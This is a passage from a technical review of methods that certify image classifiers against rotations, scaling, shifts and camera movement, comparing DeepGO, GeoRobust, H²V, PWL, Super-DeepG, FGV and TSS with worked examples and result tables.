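m(κ) = f_c(X_κ) − max_{i≠c} fᵢ(X_κ)

The classifier is correct wherever m is positive. Suppose the margin never changes faster than L per unit of κ. Then, as in DeepG's search over the brightness of a single pixel, everywhere in an interval of width d with centre κ₀,

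m(κ) ≥ m(κ₀) − L · d/2

In an invented example, a 2-degree interval has a margin of 0.8 at its centre, and the margin can change by at most 0.5 per degree. No angle in the interval is more than one degree from the centre, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 throughout, and a single run of the network certifies the interval. If the margin at the centre were 0.4, the bound would be −0.1 and the interval would have to be split in half. Both halves would be certified if the margin at each of their centres exceeded 0.25.

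Applying the inequality to the margin instead of to single pixels avoids the errors that build up as bounds pass through the layers. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes.

The number of runs depends on the smallest margin and the number of parameters. If the rate limit is the same and the margin falls to 0.1, the intervals must be narrower than 0.4 degrees, so an even grid over 60 degrees takes just over 150 runs. With three such parameters, all three can lower the margin at once, so the intervals must be a third as wide and the grid takes about 450³, or 91 million, runs. Practical methods therefore search adaptively and divide the range finely only where the margin is low.

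### DeepGO: a sawtooth below the curve

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built such a search for general inputs. Their tool, DeepGO, finds the lowest and highest values that a network's output can take over a box of inputs. From each evaluated point it draws two lines that fall away to the left and right with slope K. Together the lines form a sawtooth, which stays below the true curve if K is a valid rate limit. Between neighbouring points a and b, the lowest point of the sawtooth has height

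z = ½ · (m(a) + m(b)) − ½ · K · (b − a)

DeepGO evaluates the network at the parameter value where the sawtooth is lowest, which splits that tooth into two higher ones. It repeats this until the sawtooth's lowest point is within a tolerance ε of the lowest value found. Suppose the margin is 0.8 at 0 degrees and 0.6 at 2 degrees, with K = 0.5. The tooth reaches down to 0.2 at 1.2 degrees. If the network's margin there is 0.5, the two new teeth both reach down to 0.35, so the proved lower bound rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

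For several inputs, DeepGO runs a complete search over the other inputs for each trial value of the first. The computation therefore grows quickly with the number of inputs but hardly at all with the number of neurons. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds, compared with almost eight minutes for SHERLOCK, a verifier based on constraint solving.

Ruan and colleagues trained seven MNIST networks with 5 to 19 layers on images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They then tested the networks by letting eight chosen pixels take any brightness from 0 to 1, not by rotating or shifting the images. For a picture of a 0, one network's confidence in the right class stayed between 74% and nearly 100%. For a picture of a 9, another network's confidence fell to 1.8%.

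### Where the rate limit comes from

Ruan and colleagues derive limits on how fast the output of each common type of layer can change with its input (Lipschitz constants). Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network, but it is usually far too high. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each would give 1,024, even if no input makes all ten stretch a change by their maximum at once. Computing the smallest valid limit for a network exactly is NP-hard.

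As a shortcut, DeepGO sets K to the steepest slope measured so far between neighbouring points, multiplied by a factor η greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that the search still converges, because the steepest measured slope approaches the steepest true slope as the number of points grows.

This argument has a gap, because a slope measured between two points can never exceed the true rate limit and may be far below it. η therefore has to make up a difference of unknown size. The measured slopes approach the true limit only if the points fill the whole range, which they do not in this search. Suppose the lowest margin found is 0.5, and elsewhere two points one degree apart both have a margin of 0.8. With an estimated K of 0.4, the lowest point of the tooth between them is 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the search does not evaluate anything there. If the margin drops to −0.1 halfway between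 the two points, DeepGO misses the failure unless a steeper slope elsewhere raises K. A later version of the method, *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), sets K by the same rule.

### GeoRobust: ImageNet classifiers in seconds

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the search to rotation, scaling and shifts. Its tool, GeoRobust, uses DIRECT, an optimization algorithm from 1993 that needs no rate limit to decide where to search. GeoRobust rescales the parameter ranges to a cube with sides of length 1 and evaluates the margin at the centre. It then cuts boxes into thirds along their longest sides and evaluates the new centres.

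At each step, DIRECT cuts the boxes that could contain the lowest margin of all for at least one possible rate limit K. Suppose box A has half-width 1/18 and a margin of 0.3 at its centre, while boxes B and C both have half-width 1/6, with margins of 0.5 and 0.6. A could reach the lowest value if K is below 1.8, and B could if K is above 1.8. C never qualifies, because B is equally wide and has a lower margin at its centre. GeoRobust also cuts some of the next-best boxes, since a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images in little more time than a single one.

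One of the largest boxes always qualifies, so every box gets cut eventually. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K̃ · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

where K̃ is the true rate limit over the cube. This is a guarantee about the long run. If K̃ were 10, 150 rounds would bring the search within 0.07 of the minimum for one parameter, but only within 1.9 for three. Nobody knows K̃ for these networks, so a user can't tell how many rounds are enough.

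To report a result when it stops, GeoRobust estimates a lower bound on the margin:

m(c) − K̂ · ½ · (sum of the side lengths of the box around c)

Here c is the point with the lowest margin found, the side lengths are in the original units, and K̂ is the steepest slope measured anywhere in the search. GeoRobust counts an image as verified if this estimate is positive. Wang and colleagues state that the bound holds if the box around c contains the true minimum. The bound also requires K̂ to be at least as large as the steepest slope between c and that minimum, which the measurements do not guarantee.

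Suppose GeoRobust cuts a rotation range of −3 to 3 degrees into three equal pieces and finds margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 at their centres. The measured slopes between centres are 0.1 and 0.15 per degree, so it estimates the lowest margin as 0.6 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.45 and counts the image as verified. If the margin could actually change by as much as 1 per degree, it could fall to −0.3 between the first two centres.

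### What GeoRobust found

Wang and colleagues first ran GeoRobust on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues had trained for TSS. For comparison, they tested each image at up to 2,000 points on a grid.

| Transformation, up to the stated amount either way | GeoRobust: verified | Grid search: no failure | TSS: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 50° | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
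| MNIST, scaling 30% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74.8% | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 30° | 66.4% | 66.4% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 30% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 58.8% |

GeoRobust matches the grid search in every row, so it leaves no gap between verified images and those with known failures. But it is close to a grid search itself here, because Wang and colleagues allowed five successive cuts into thirds, which gives at most 3⁵ = 243 pieces, and GeoRobust used 244 evaluations per image on average. The agreement shows only that testing about 244 points per image found the same failures as a finer grid. The TSS figures are lower partly because TSS has to prove that its classifier is stable between the angles it samples.

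On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 74%, against rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in both directions. (They could not use the TSS networks, whose clean accuracy for rotations was only 20.8% on their machine instead of the reported 46.2%.)

| Transformation | GeoRobust: verified | Evaluations | Time | Grid search: no failure | Evaluations | Time |
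|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% | 667 | 2.4 s | 58% | 2,000 | 4.7 s |
| Rotation and shift | 46% | 1,187 | 4.1 s | 49% | 10,000 | 29 s |
| Rotation, shift and scaling | 46% | 1,295 | 4.5 s | 46% | 100,000 | 251 s |

GeoRobust searches for failures efficiently. In the last row, 8,000 random trials per image took four times as long and gave an accuracy estimate of 49%, three points above GeoRobust's figure. But 1,295 evaluations over four parameters are very few for showing that no failure exists. Spread evenly, they would allow six values of each parameter, with angles almost 7 degrees apart and shifts more than 7 pixels apart. GeoRobust concentrates its evaluations where the margin is low, so they are even sparser elsewhere.

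Wang and colleagues then compared 18 ImageNet classifiers under the same combination of transformations. GeoRobust used between about 800 and 1,700 evaluations per image on average, and took about 3 to 11 seconds. These are five of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct at the worst point found | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
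| Swin (vision transformer) | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ViT, large (vision transformer) | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| BEiT, large (vision transformer) | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The third column does not depend on a rate limit, because each failure is an actual transformed image that the network misclassifies. For the best network, it shows that at most 65.6% of the test images are safe. The last column depends on the estimated slope.

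Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust, and that extra depth helps more than extra width, but the correlation between size and robustness is loose. Under the worst transformation found for each image, gMLP, with 19 million parameters, correctly classifies 40.8% of images, while Swin, with 88 million, correctly classifies 34.6%. ResNet-152 does no better than ResNet-101.

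### H²V: several parameters on one line

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) introduces H²V, a method that turns a search over several parameters into a search over one. It uses a Hilbert curve, a continuous line that passes through every point in the box of parameter values. Each position s on the line, from 0 to 1, stands for one combination of parameters, so the method can build its lower bound along a single axis.

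The line has to turn so often that a short step along it can cross a comparatively large distance in the box. A Lipschitz constant no longer limits the change in the margin, but a *Hölder constant* H does:

|m(s) − m(t)| ≤ H · |s − t|^(1/d)

where d is the number of parameters. Suppose H = 2 and the line is cut into 100 equal pieces, one of which has a margin of 0.8 at its centre. No point of the piece is more than 0.005 from the centre, so with two parameters the margin is at least 0.8 − 2 × √0.005 = 0.66. With four parameters, the bound is only 0.27. The curve removes the need for nested searches, but it doesn't remove the cost of extra parameters.

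H²V estimates the Hölder constant and refines the estimate as it searches. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied it to ImageNet classifiers from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 and to vision transformers. They also used it on networks that classify video clips from the Kinetics and UCF101 datasets, and they describe this as a first for geometric changes.

### Is H²V sound?

Cohen and colleagues, who work on verifying aircraft landing systems, list H²V under "unsound methods" in their 2026 paper. They say only that such methods and randomized smoothing lack the deterministic and sound guarantees they need.

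Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that Hölder optimization "might theoretically converge to a local minimum", in which case H²V could certify an image as robust when it is not. They identify conditions under which the method is provably sound, and add heuristics to reduce the risk when those conditions don't hold. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, and SoundnessBench, a collection designed to expose verifiers that certify false statements.

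The two accounts are compatible. A method that is sound under certain conditions gives a certificate only when someone has shown that those conditions hold for the given network and image. Otherwise Cohen and colleagues are right to call it unsound. The benchmark results suggest wrong certificates are rare but can't rule them out. Even 300 correct results in a row would be consistent with an error rate of 1%. A smoothing certificate can also be wrong, but its theorem limits how often, and there is no comparable limit for certificates that rely on an estimated Hölder constant.

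To turn any of these searches into a proof, a program would need a proved upper limit on the margin's rate of change and would have to show that the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive on every piece of the range. Such a limit is the product of two others: how fast the image changes with the parameter, and how fast the margin changes with the image. Li and colleagues and Batten and colleagues already bound the first for interpolated transformations, but the second is harder to bound.

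One option is to compute a separate limit on how fast the network's scores can change in each small region, which can be much lower than a single limit for all inputs. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) does this with interval bounds on a network's derivatives, though for a different purpose. Another option is to design the network so that its scores can't change faster than its input. Such networks have performed poorly on ImageNet, and *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, scales them to billions of parameters.

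For such a network, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times the length of the change in the image. If the image changes by a length of at most 10 per pixel of shift, the margin changes by at most 14.1 per pixel. If the margin is also at least 0.5 at every point tested, about 60 runs would certify all horizontal shifts of up to two pixels either way, and about 13,000 would cover horizontal and vertical shifts together. This would work like TSS, except that the radius around each copy of the image would be proved rather than estimated from random samples.

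## 2024 to 2026: tighter and faster linear bounds

DeepG, the 2019 method of Balunović and colleagues, encloses the brightness of each pixel between two straight lines, which fit poorly where the brightness curve bends sharply. In 2024, Batten and colleagues narrowed the gap by using more lines. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues kept DeepG's single pair of lines but computed it up to hundreds of times faster, which let them split the parameter range into smaller pieces.

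### Bounds made of several lines

Batten and colleagues' method, PWL (for piecewise linear), places q lines below the brightness p_κ and q lines above it:

maxⱼ (wⱼ · κ + bⱼ) ≤ p_κ ≤ minⱼ (w′ⱼ · κ + b′ⱼ)

At each parameter, only the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper lines matter.

This helps at the kinks that bilinear interpolation produces. In the earlier example of Bounja and Sakat's formula, the brightness falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the sampling point moves one pixel in one direction, and to 0.2 in the other. The curve is tent-shaped, with an average height of 0.6. A single upper line cannot pass below the peak, so its average height is at least 0.9. Two upper lines can follow the two sides exactly, which removes the 0.3 gap between the averages.

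Adding more lines to PWL does not tighten the lower bound on this curve. The maximum of several straight lines can't form a peak, so the bound can't rise above the straight line between the two ends of the tent, and its average gap stays at 0.3.

This limit comes from keeping the enclosed region convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each line adds a linear inequality that every point in the region must satisfy. If two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point between them. A lower bound that followed the tent would need an either-or condition, which verifiers handle much less efficiently. With more lines, PWL approaches the smallest convex region around the curve rather than the curve itself. Batten and colleagues found that PWL works best for curves with a single sharp bend.

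### Fitting the lines

Fitting all the lines jointly is hard because the interval where each line is highest depends on the other lines. Batten and colleagues therefore divide the range into q parts beforehand and solve a separate linear program for each. The line for each part minimizes the average gap to the samples in that part, but it must stay below the samples in the whole range, because it could otherwise rise above the curve in another part.

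There is a way to divide the range that makes these separate lines jointly optimal, but finding it is infeasible. Batten and colleagues instead use a heuristic to split the range in two. They first compute DeepG's pair of lines, then split at the sample farthest from the opposite line.

In the DeepG example, an MNIST pixel has brightness 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best single upper line is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which is 0.41 too high at the last sample. The sample farthest above the lower line is at 0.4 radians. Splitting the range there adds a second upper line, 1.665 − 1.75φ, which passes through the last two samples and reduces the largest gap between the upper bound and the samples to 0.015.

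As in DeepG, a branch-and-bound search finds the largest violation, which determines how far to shift the bound. PWL runs this search separately for each line, over that line's part of the range.

### Why PWL uses a mixed-integer solver

DeepPoly, the verifier behind DeepG, keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron, so it can't take in the extra lines. Batten and colleagues use VENUS, which turns the whole question into a mixed-integer linear program: an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The pixel lines enter it unchanged, however many there are. In the standard encoding, a ReLU with input y between l < 0 and u > 0 and output z becomes

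z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u · s,  z ≤ y − l · (1 − s),  with s either 0 or 1.

These constraints force z = y when s = 1 and z = 0 when s = 0. The solver then looks for the lowest possible margin between the classes. An ordinary linear program could also include the extra pixel lines, but it would let s take fractional values, which would reintroduce the gap at each ReLU.

With k undecided ReLUs, an exact solver must account for 2ᵏ combinations of s. It rules out most of them in groups, but its running time can still grow very quickly. Batten and colleagues therefore prefer one run on a tight region to many runs on narrow pieces of the range.

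They compared one line per bound with PWL on 50 MNIST images, without cutting the range and with a limit of 30 minutes per image. These are the results for a small convolutional network:

| Transformation | One line: certified | PWL: certified | One line: time | PWL: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shear 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
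| Shift 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The paper reports up to 32% more resolved cases, which matches the gain of 32 percentage points, or 16 images, for shears and shifts. PWL was also faster, because the solver reaches a positive margin sooner on a tighter region. The gain was at most six percentage points on a two-layer network, and neither method certified more than 2% of the images on a six-layer network.

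VENUS also reports counterexamples, but these may be images that no transformation produces. For shears on the two-layer network, VENUS with one line per bound found counterexamples for 80% of the images. If these were all real, at most 20% of the images could be robust, but VENUS with PWL bounds certified 26%. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of the counterexamples were not real sheared images.

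The gain is smaller when the range is already split into pieces. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of the correctly classified images (91 images), compared with 87.8% (86 images) for DeepG. VENUS with one line per bound certified 89, so three of the five extra images come from the verifier and two from the additional lines. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2 degrees with shears of up to 2%, PWL certified 66%, one percentage point more than VENUS with one line per bound.

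### Super-DeepG: a formula for the best line

Cohen and colleagues' tool, Super-DeepG, searches for the same line as DeepG but does not need a linear program. The best lower line, meaning the one with the smallest average gap to the samples, must touch at least one sample. If a line lay below every sample and the smallest gap were 0.02, raising it by 0.02 would reduce the average gap and keep the line valid at the samples.

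If the line touches the sample with angle θₚ and brightness gₚ, only its slope A remains to be found. To stay below another sample (θₖ, gₖ), the slope must be at most

(gₖ − gₚ) / (θₖ − θₚ)

if that sample is to the right, and at least this ratio if it is to the left. The average gap equals a constant plus A · (θₚ − θ̄), where θ̄ is the average sampled angle. The best slope is thus the smallest one allowed if θₚ is above average, and the largest one allowed if θₚ is below average. (The formula printed in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round.)

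In the five-sample example, suppose the line touches the last sample, at 0.7 radians. The ratios for the other four samples are −0.9, −1.06, −1.6 and −1.75. These samples all lie to the left of the touching point, so the slope must be at least the largest ratio, −0.9. This gives 1.07 − 0.9φ, the same line that DeepG's linear program found. Super-DeepG tries every sample as the touching point and keeps the valid line with the smallest average gap. This takes only divisions and comparisons, which a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

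### A fixed mesh instead of a search

The line still has to be corrected for the angles between the samples. DeepG's branch-and-bound search chooses each cut according to the results so far and takes a different path for every pixel, which suits a graphics processor badly. Super-DeepG instead divides the range into N equal cells and evaluates the gap r between the curve and the line at the centre of every cell. It then moves the line by

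δ = minᵢ r(centre of cell i) − L · d/(2N)

where d is the width of the range and L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap. The last term covers whatever can happen between a centre and the edge of its cell. To keep it within DeepG's tolerance ε, N must satisfy

N ≥ L · d/(2ε)

With L = 29 per radian, a range of 1 degree (0.0175 radians) and ε = 0.001, the mesh needs 29 × 0.0175/0.002, or about 250 cells. A coarser mesh would give a looser bound that is still sound, because the correction grows with cell size. Super-DeepG also computes a separate L for each part of the range, so flat stretches of the curve need little correction.

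A shift has two parameters, so the lower line becomes a plane. The best plane can be chosen to touch three samples that don't lie on one line. Super-DeepG computes the plane through every such set of three, discards planes that rise above any other sample, and keeps the one with the smallest average gap. Ten samples give 120 sets, but 1,000 would give 166 million, so the method depends on a few samples being enough.

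With two parameters, the mesh becomes a grid of N² cells, and the correction includes one term L · d/(2N) for each direction. Using 250 cells per direction takes 62,500 evaluations per pixel, and four parameters would take 3.9 billion. Cohen and colleagues tested rotation, scaling, shear and shifts only separately, so their results do not cover the combined transformations on which DeepG left the most images undecided.

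### The same certificates in less time

Cohen and colleagues ran both tools on Balunović and colleagues' networks, using 100 test images for each setting:

| Transformation, up to the stated amount either way | Pieces | Clean accuracy | DeepG: certified | DeepG: time per image | Super-DeepG: certified | Super-DeepG: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 60 | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
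| MNIST, rotation 30° | 10 | 98% | 86% | 48.38 s | 86% | 1.14 s |
| MNIST, scaling 2% | 1 | 100% | 98% | 4.25 s | 99% | 0.16 s |
| MNIST, shift 1 pixel, both directions | 100 | 99% | 98% | 460.93 s | 98% | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 20 | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 65% | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 2 | 79% | 69% | 248.13 s | 75% | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shear 2% | 2 | 72% | 69% | 278.29 s | 69% | 0.71 s |

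Super-DeepG certifies at least as many images in every row. The ten-piece MNIST run takes longer than the 60-piece run because it uses a much finer mesh and 1,000 samples per pixel instead of 10. With 10 samples, the CIFAR-10 rotations take 1.90 seconds instead of 7.58, and the certified accuracy is still 65%.

Super-DeepG ran 27 to 527 times faster than DeepG, but part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor, which DeepG can't use, and DeepG ran on an ordinary processor slower than the one in its original experiments.

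### Narrower pieces or more lines

On MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, PWL is more precise than Super-DeepG when both use ten pieces, certifying 91 images compared with 86. With 60 pieces, Super-DeepG certifies all 98 images that the network classifies correctly, taking 0.40 seconds per image. Batten and colleagues reported 28.3 seconds for PWL, but the times come from different computers because Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL. Batten and colleagues describe their ten pieces as 3 degrees wide, which would cover only half the range, while Cohen and colleagues assume 6 degrees.

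DeepG also certifies 98 images when the range is cut into 60 pieces, so the gain in precision comes from cutting the range. Super-DeepG makes this practical by passing its linear bounds to CROWN, which is looser than VENUS but so much faster that 60 runs usually take less time than one run of a mixed-integer solver.

Measurements by Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, also favour cutting the rotation range into smaller pieces. They reimplemented PWL with two lines above and two below each curve, and measured the area between the bounds. For 20-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, their version reduced the area by 7%. But the area for a 20-degree range was 13 times as large as for a 5-degree range. If every 5-degree piece had the same area as the one they measured, the total for four pieces would be less than a third of the area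 for the 20-degree range.

Extra lines may still be worthwhile with several parameters, because the pieces multiply. But Batten and colleagues' only test with two parameters is the CIFAR-10 experiment in which PWL gained one point.

### Comparison with FGV

FGV, the interval-based verifier of Yang and colleagues, splits the range most finely and works best on networks trained for it with CGT. Cohen and colleagues compared it with Super-DeepG, using 10,000 test images for CGT networks and 100 for networks without geometric training.

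| Network and transformation | Clean accuracy | FGV: certified | FGV: time per image | Super-DeepG: certified | Super-DeepG: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained with CGT** | | | | | |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.2% | 94.2% | 0.002 s | 94.3% | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 1.04 s | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 0.79 s | 13.0% | 1.28 s |
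| **Not trained with CGT** | | | | | |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98% | 70% | 2.81 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74% | 23% | 44.4 s | 65% | 1.90 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 59% | 10% | 10.9 s | 18% | 3.73 s |
| TinyImageNet, scaling 2% | 59% | 35% | 13.0 s | 36% | 4.34 s |
| TinyImageNet, shear 2% | 59% | 47% | 9.0 s | 48% | 3.16 s |

Super-DeepG and FGV tie on CGT networks because Cohen and colleagues chose Super-DeepG's pieces so that it would certify about as many images as FGV, then compared the times. The results therefore don't show whether narrower pieces would let Super-DeepG certify more. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG needed 1,600 pieces, while FGV used 100,000.

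On the CIFAR-10 network without CGT, FGV certifies at most 23% of images. Making the pieces another ten times narrower raised its time from 44 to 443 seconds per image without certifying any more images. Rounding is probably the cause, because in exact arithmetic interval bounds would keep tightening as the pieces shrink. The narrowest pieces were two millionths of a degree wide, close to the precision limit of the number format that graphics processors normally use.

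On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with 59% clean accuracy. The CGT network in the table is less accurate, at 26%, and has 13% certified, though on different images. Super-DeepG left 41 of the 59 correctly classified images undecided. FGV ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues tried narrower pieces for the rotations. For scaling and shear, FGV came within one percentage point of Super-DeepG but took about three times as long.

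### Errors in the Lipschitz constants

DeepG, PWL and Super-DeepG all need a valid Lipschitz constant to make their lines sound. Durand and colleagues give this upper limit for a transformation with one parameter:

L = |w| + Sₓ · Vₓ + S_y · V_y

Here w is the steepest slope among the lines of the bound, Sₓ and S_y are the steepest slopes of the interpolated brightness in the x and y directions, and Vₓ and V_y are the highest speeds of the source point.

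Durand and colleagues had to add a missing term, |w|, to the PWL code. They also made it check parameters it had skipped when looking for the highest speed. For a rotation, this speed can peak between the two ends of the range. For the pixel (2, 1), the vertical speed of the source point is 2.221 pixel widths per radian at 20 degrees and 2.232 at 30 degrees, but 2.236 at 26.6 degrees. If the constant is too small, the correction is also too small, and the line may cross the curve.

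Cohen and colleagues took Super-DeepG's Lipschitz constants from the PWL code, so it needs the same check. The missing |w| would probably have little effect on their results. A line through two samples can't be steeper than the curve at its steepest, so with the mesh worked out above, the correction would be too small by at most about 0.001, or a quarter of one of the 256 brightness levels. The error would still matter, because a deterministic certificate is supposed to hold without exception.

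### From rotated pictures to a moving camera

Durand and colleagues changed PWL mainly to cover movements of the camera. Two photographs of a flat surface from different viewpoints are related by a *homography*, which can make one side of the surface look larger than the other. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the source point of the pixel (x, y), measured from the centre of the image, is

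x₀ = f · (f sin ψ + x cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − x sin ψ),  y₀ = f · y/(f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 40 and a turn of 5 degrees, y₀ is 1.026y for pixels ten columns to the right of the centre and 0.982y for pixels ten columns to the left. No combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift does this, because all of these keep parallel lines parallel. The formulas break down where the denominator is zero, but in the experiments this happened only for turns of at least 72 degrees. For smaller turns the brightness has a Lipschitz constant, and the rest of the method works as before.

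The table gives the share of images that Durand and colleagues certified for turns of 0 to 5 degrees, using 100 images per dataset and without cutting the range:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (the same as rotating the picture) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Turn up or down | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turn sideways | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For sideways turns on MNIST, the share falls from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera movement. The numbers alone don't establish this, because a network can also fail the test on an image that lies within the bounds but that no camera movement produces. Such failures become more likely as the range widens, and splitting the 10-degree range would help show how many of the failures are real.

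## How large the certified angles and shifts are, and what they cost

For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, the published results are 87.8% for DeepG, 70.6% for TSS and 63.2% for FGV on a network trained with CGT. DeepG seems well ahead, but its figure is a share of the images that its network classifies correctly, while the other two are shares of all test images. The conversion is

share of all images = share of correctly classified images × clean accuracy

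| Method | Share of correctly classified images | Clean accuracy | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 87.8% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| TSS | 84.9% | 83.2% | 70.6% |
| FGV with CGT | 78.5% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

DeepG certifies the largest share of the images its network classifies correctly, but TSS certifies the most images overall because its network classifies more of them correctly.

The 62.5% is an estimate because DeepG's 87.8% comes from only 100 test images. When Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG, the network classified 74 of 100 images correctly and DeepG certified 65 of them, again 87.8%. The certified accuracy on those images is 65%, but 62.5% is the better estimate for the whole test set.

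Converting to a share of all images can reverse a ranking. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2 degrees with shears of up to 2%, PWL certifies about 45% of all images, compared with 51% for FGV. Batten and colleagues report 66% for PWL, but that is a share of the images their network classifies correctly, and its clean accuracy is 68.5%.

### Other obstacles to comparison

The test sets contain 100 images for DeepG and Super-DeepG, 500 for TSS and 10,000 for FGV. For results around 65%, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 9 percentage points with 100 images, 4 with 500 and 1 with 10,000. TSS's lead over DeepG in the table could be due to chance, but its lead over FGV is too large to be due to chance.

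Semantify-NN's results are average certified angles, not the percentage of images certified at a given angle. From its average of 46.24 degrees on MNIST, Li and colleagues calculate that certified accuracy at 50 degrees is at most 92.48%. If more images were certified for at least 50 degrees, the average would be above 0.9248 × 50 = 46.24 degrees. Certified accuracy at 50 degrees could also be zero, because the average would be the same if every image were certified for exactly 46.24 degrees.

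Unlike DeepG, TSS uses a circular mask for rotations. Adding one to DeepG halved the number of CIFAR-10 images it certified. For shifts, some methods limit the total distance and others limit each direction separately.

Computing time depends heavily on the computer and the settings. Two reruns of DeepG on the CIFAR-10 rotations both certified 65%, but one took 78 seconds per image and the other 2,390.

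### The methods side by side

The following table gives each result as a share of all test images. It leaves out DeformRS and CC-Cert, whose guarantees are weaker. For DistSPT, the clean figure is the certified accuracy at 0 degrees.

| Range, either way | Method | Certified | Clean | Certificate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, rotation** | | | | | |
| 30° | DeepG | 86% | 98% | deterministic | 19–48 s |
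| 30° | PWL | 91% | 98% | deterministic | 28 s |
| 30° | FGV with CGT | 94.2% | 99.2% | deterministic | 0.002 s |
| 30° | Super-DeepG | 98% | 98% | deterministic | 0.40 s |
| 50° | DistSPT | 82% | 93% | probabilistic | 74 s |
| 50° | TSS | 97.4% | 99.4% | probabilistic | 20 s |
| **CIFAR-10, rotation** | | | | | |
| 10° | DeepG | 65% | 74% | deterministic | 78–2,390 s |
| 10° | Super-DeepG | 65% | 74% | deterministic | 1.9 s |
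| 10° | FGV with CGT | 63.2% | 80.5% | deterministic | 1.0 s |
| 10° | DistSPT | 37% | 43% | probabilistic | 144 s |
| 10° | TSS | 70.6% | 83.2% | probabilistic | 53 s |
| 30° | TSS | 63.6% | 82.6% | probabilistic | 141 s |
| **Photographs, rotation** | | | | | |
| TinyImageNet, 5° | FGV with CGT (WideResNet) | 17.4% | 32.2% | deterministic | 1.0 s |
| TinyImageNet, 5° | Super-DeepG | 18% | 59% | deterministic | 3.7 s |
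| ImageNet, 20° | GeoRobust | 58% | 74% | none (estimated bound) | 2.4 s |
| ImageNet, 30° | TSS | 30.4% | 46.2% | probabilistic | 2,358 s |
| **Scaling** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | Super-DeepG | 75% | 79% | deterministic | 0.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | TSS | 58.8% | 79.8% | probabilistic | 42 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2% | Super-DeepG | 36% | 59% | deterministic | 4.3 s |
| ImageNet, 30% | TSS | 26.4% | 50.8% | probabilistic | 1,201 s |
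| **Shifts by any distance, in each direction** | | | | | |
| MNIST, 1 pixel | Super-DeepG | 98% | 99% | deterministic | 1.3 s |
| MNIST, 2 pixels | DeepG | 77% | 99.1% | deterministic | 368 s |
| MNIST, 2 pixels | FGV with CGT | 89.8% | 99.2% | deterministic | 0.009 s |
| **Shifts by whole pixels, total distance** | | | | | |
| MNIST, 8 pixels | TSS | 99.6% | 99.6% | probabilistic | 10 s |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | TSS | 80.8% | 87.0% | probabilistic | 39 s |
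| ImageNet, 100 pixels | TSS | 50.0% | 72.6% | probabilistic | 162 s |

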